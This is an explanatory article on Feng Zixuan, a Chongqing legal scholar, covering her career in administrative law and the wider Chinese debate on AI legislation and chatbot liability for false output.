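# Feng Zixuan: career and work in AI law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law

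## Feng Zixuan's education, posts and grants

Feng Zixuan (冯子轩) is a legal scholar at Southwest University of Political Science and Law (西南政法大学, SWUPL) in Chongqing, China, who works on the governance of artificial intelligence. Her background is in administrative law, which sets out what government bodies may do and how people can challenge them. Osgoode Hall Law School at York University in Toronto listed her as an associate professor and deputy dean at SWUPL ahead of a research visit due to begin in November 2016.

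That listing is about ten years old, so she may well have risen from associate professor to professor since 2016. It also gives her name only in Roman letters, and several different Chinese names are romanized as "Zixuan Feng". The university is the same, so this is probably 冯子轩.

### Ranks and units at a Chinese law university

The main academic ranks in China run from lecturer (讲师) through associate professor (副教授) to professor (教授). Deans and deputy deans hold an academic rank alongside their administrative job, so a deputy dean can be an associate professor. Schools (学院) teach students and employ most of the staff. Research centres run projects and conferences, and their fellows usually also hold a post in a school.

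SWUPL plays a visible part in Chinese debates on digital law. According to Beijing Normal University Law School, SWUPL's president, Lin Wei, argued in a keynote on the rule of law online that the internet, big data and AI are giving rise to a new form of civilisation. SWUPL professor Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) helped draft a model AI law for China.

### China's rules on AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and other authorities issue separate measures for particular AI technologies as they emerge. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the measures now cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the technology behind deepfakes), generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content, AI ethics and AI services that behave like people. General statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information underlie these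 measures, but none is aimed directly at AI, according to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Regulators enacted them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They were China's first legislation dedicated to generative AI, according to *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a report by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所), and they place duties on users as well as providers. They mainly regulate the content that public-facing services put out, and the first of their five principles is to uphold "socialist core values". They are also meant to leave room for innovation, and *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* attributes tensions in their provisions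 to these two aims.

By the spring of 2024, as 金杜律师事务所 noted, the Beijing Internet Court had ruled on whether AI-generated material can be protected by copyright, and the Guangzhou Internet Court on a generative AI provider's liability for infringement. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes. Four days later 人民网's *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026), an article on the website of the *People's Daily*, discussed how to protect rights in the data that AI training generates, what liability follows from using AI to spread rumours, and whether special rules apply to road accidents that involve driving systems.

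Legal academics have also written their own draft laws, hoping the legislature will take them up. The best-known, the scholars' draft of 16 March 2024, has no legal force. The English translation of the draft, Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists Zheng as a drafter, along with colleagues from several other law schools, Beihang University and a state-affiliated telecoms research academy. The draft covers both public and private uses of AI. It pays special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for non-compliance, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, 2024).

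Zheng also contributed to a forum on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024, in *人工智能法*), published in Beihang University's social science journal. Feng is not among its eight authors. The journal's editors observed that the scholars' draft and a rival model law had helped make legislation the mainstream view among academics, but that the law's aims, structure and detailed rules were still seriously disputed.

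Part of that dispute is about how much a law should try to do at once. China Daily reported that Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another contributor to the forum, called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" without which AI's potential could become a risk. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, objects that the common demand for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treats AI as uniform, when systems differ in what they can do and where people use them. On this view, a statute built around a list of feared risks would fit the technology badly.

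By June 2026, when that essay appeared, China had committed to moving on to drafting an AI law. It had evidently not passed one by 20 September, when Li Shuguang, dean of the law school at Tianjin University, called for faster work on a basic AI law, according to *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (陈, 2026).

### Feng's career to 2016

Feng earned a master's in constitutional and administrative law and a PhD with honours from SWUPL. Osgoode gives no dates for either degree and no subject for the doctorate.

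In 2009 and 2010 Feng was an assistant judge for administrative litigation, in which individuals and companies sue government bodies over their decisions. She worked at the High People's Court of Chongqing Municipality, which is one level below the Supreme People's Court because Chongqing has the status of a province. The post gave her experience of regulatory disputes in court before she taught the subject.

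SWUPL employed her as a lecturer in administrative law from 2011 and as an associate professor from 2013. By the time of the Canadian visit, she belonged to what Osgoode calls the "school of Applicable Law" and was "Deputy Dean of Law Enforcement". Both phrases look like literal translations, but Osgoode doesn't give the Chinese names. The second could mean the deputy head of a unit that teaches law enforcement, or a deputy dean of the school whose area of responsibility was law enforcement. Either way, it was a management post, and she held it fairly early, only about three years after becoming an associate professor.

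She also held a separate research affiliation as a fellow of SWUPL's China Arbitration Research Centre. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private panel decide it instead of a court, so the field is rather different from lawsuits against the government.

According to Osgoode, the visit to Toronto was planned to last from November 2016 to October 2017.

Feng's research interests at this point were comparative administrative law, government regulation and public policy in China, above all environmental policy. She held that better regulation is a key part of reforming Chinese government and that it can "bridge the gap between public policy and enacted law". AI was not among her interests, and nothing in the 2016 profile shows that she had begun to move towards it. Her interests could plausibly have led her there, however. The Interim Measures are rules made by administrative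 agencies, and China relies heavily on such rules because it has no general AI law. Administrative law ordinarily deals with how far an agency's powers reach and what a company can do when it thinks the agency has exceeded them. Environmental regulators, too, have long had to act on risks that they cannot measure well.

### Grants

By 2016, Feng had received funding from the National Social Science Fund of China and Chongqing's municipal social science fund for work on environmental policy and the control of environmental risk. Osgoode does not give the grants' titles or years. It refers to "her research projects", which suggests that she led them as principal investigator, but the phrase could also loosely describe projects in which she only participated.

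How strongly such grants indicate a scholar's standing depends on their level and category. Chinese universities sort public research grants by the body that funds them. National grants generally carry the most prestige, followed by those from ministries and then those from provinces or municipalities such as Chongqing. The awards Peking University Law School (2025) lists for its staff include grants from the national fund, the education and justice ministries, and the city of Beijing.

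The national fund has its own categories. Peking University Law School's *2021年国家社科基金、教育部基金立项情况*, a list of awards from 2021, gives 800,000 yuan for a "major" national project, 350,000 for a "key" project and 200,000 for a "general" project. There is also a "youth" category. A national grant to Feng could have been any of these, and a youth award early in a career means something quite different from a major project.

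Universities and funders routinely publish the kind of details missing here. Each entry in the Peking University lists gives a project number, title, category, deadline and the name of the person in charge (负责人). In the number 24AFX014, 24 is the year and A means a key project; B means a general project and C a youth project. A similar entry for Feng's national project would show its year and category, and whether she led it. Such lists do not name ordinary participants.

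## Feng Zixuan's publications and public statements on AI law

Feng may have written 生成式人工智能应用的伦理立场与治理之道 ("The ethical position and governance of generative AI applications"), an article that uses ChatGPT as its example. It reportedly appeared in the journal of East China University of Political Science and Law around 2024, but her authorship, the date and the journal are all unconfirmed. No other publications, talks or press statements by Feng on AI law have been confirmed either, though she may well have published a good deal. The journal's table of contents would show who wrote the article.

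If the article is hers, she began working on AI sometime between the 2016 profile and about 2024. The title suggests an interest in how ethics and regulation fit together, but it doesn't show what she would require of a company whose system gives a user false or harmful output. Other Chinese scholars have made proposals on both subjects, which give a sense of the debate around her field but aren't evidence of her views.

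### Whether ethics should come before legislation

Zhi Zhenfeng and Liu Jiakun (2024) argue in *伦理先行* ("Ethics First") that a national statute on generative AI would be premature. They think that existing Chinese law already sets minimum safety standards, that nobody can yet tell where the technology and the industry are heading, and that some of the feared risks may be manufactured anxiety. They want developers, companies, civic groups, the public and regulators to work out shared ethical norms through practice, and the legislature to write those norms into law once there is enough experience.

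Much depends on how well existing law protects people. Until the ethical norms become law, someone harmed by an AI system has to rely on general statutes, and a company that ignores the norms may face no legal consequence.

A 2025 article in a Xihua University journal, *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境?*, is about the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time they are clear. According to the article, rules built around particular uses or risks tend to lag behind the technology and miss new dangers.

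The article's answer builds on "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎), a Chinese policy principle of giving new industries room to develop while guarding against serious harm. It has four parts: clear duties, room for trials and tolerated errors, participation by those affected, and review and oversight. Companies would thus have defined duties even during experiments, which Zhi and Liu's approach does not guarantee. The hard part is deciding which errors to tolerate, since a mistake that is minor for the company running a trial may be serious for a user.

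### A false answer from a chatbot

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named businessman has a conviction for fraud, it has produced what engineers call a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact. Without a general AI law, a court would turn to existing statutes and the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions.

Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that Article 3 of the opinions applies the Civil Code's ordinary fault rule unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. The businessman would therefore need to show that the company had failed to take proper care. The court would consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, what harm it could do and how widely, and whether the company had a technical means of preventing the harm. Sun thinks this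 approach protects people without burdening developers so heavily that they stop innovating.

The company would not have to check every answer in advance. In *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary for the Beijing News, Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports the reasoning of Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and what the user types, and the model produces far too much for a company to predict, review and block each item. But once a rights holder gives notice of infringing output, the company can act and should take "necessary measures", whether the output came from a hallucination or from a user who deliberately provoked it.

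In this example, the provider's clearest duty begins when the businessman complains. What he can demand is less clear, and Cheng expects real cases to settle what counts as a necessary measure. A website can delete a defamatory post, but deleting one chatbot conversation would do little for him because the chatbot may repeat the accusation in different words. An effective remedy would probably have to prevent that, perhaps with a filter on his name, which could also block true statements about him or about other people who share his name.

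He would also have trouble proving his case, because the company holds the records of what its system told people. The opinions partly correct this. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or electronic data, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt that party. Article 8 also lets a victim ask for an order to stop an infringement of personality rights, which include reputation, if there is evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. Cheng gives the example of a person whose face appears in AI-made sexual rumours, for whom a judgment six months later would come too late.

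The notice rule works less well when the victim is the user. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine and the user takes it, the user is injured before anyone can complain. The user would then have to rely on the general fault test and argue, for instance, that the company knew its system made such errors and had a workable way to prevent them.

This case also makes a distinction that Sun praises in the opinions harder to defend, because a wrong dose given by generative AI can put the user in hospital. Self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Generative AI gets different treatment because it mainly produces information and does not injure anyone directly.

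*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, proposes intervening earlier, through continuing feedback and evaluation of AI-generated content. It lists false information from hallucinations among the risks of generative AI and finds shortcomings in the Interim Measures. The proposal is modelled on "constitutional AI", a training method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. With such a process, a provider might catch a pattern of wrong doses before many users had acted on them. But the process would not by itself compensate the people it failed to protect, so it would work better alongside liability than in place of it.
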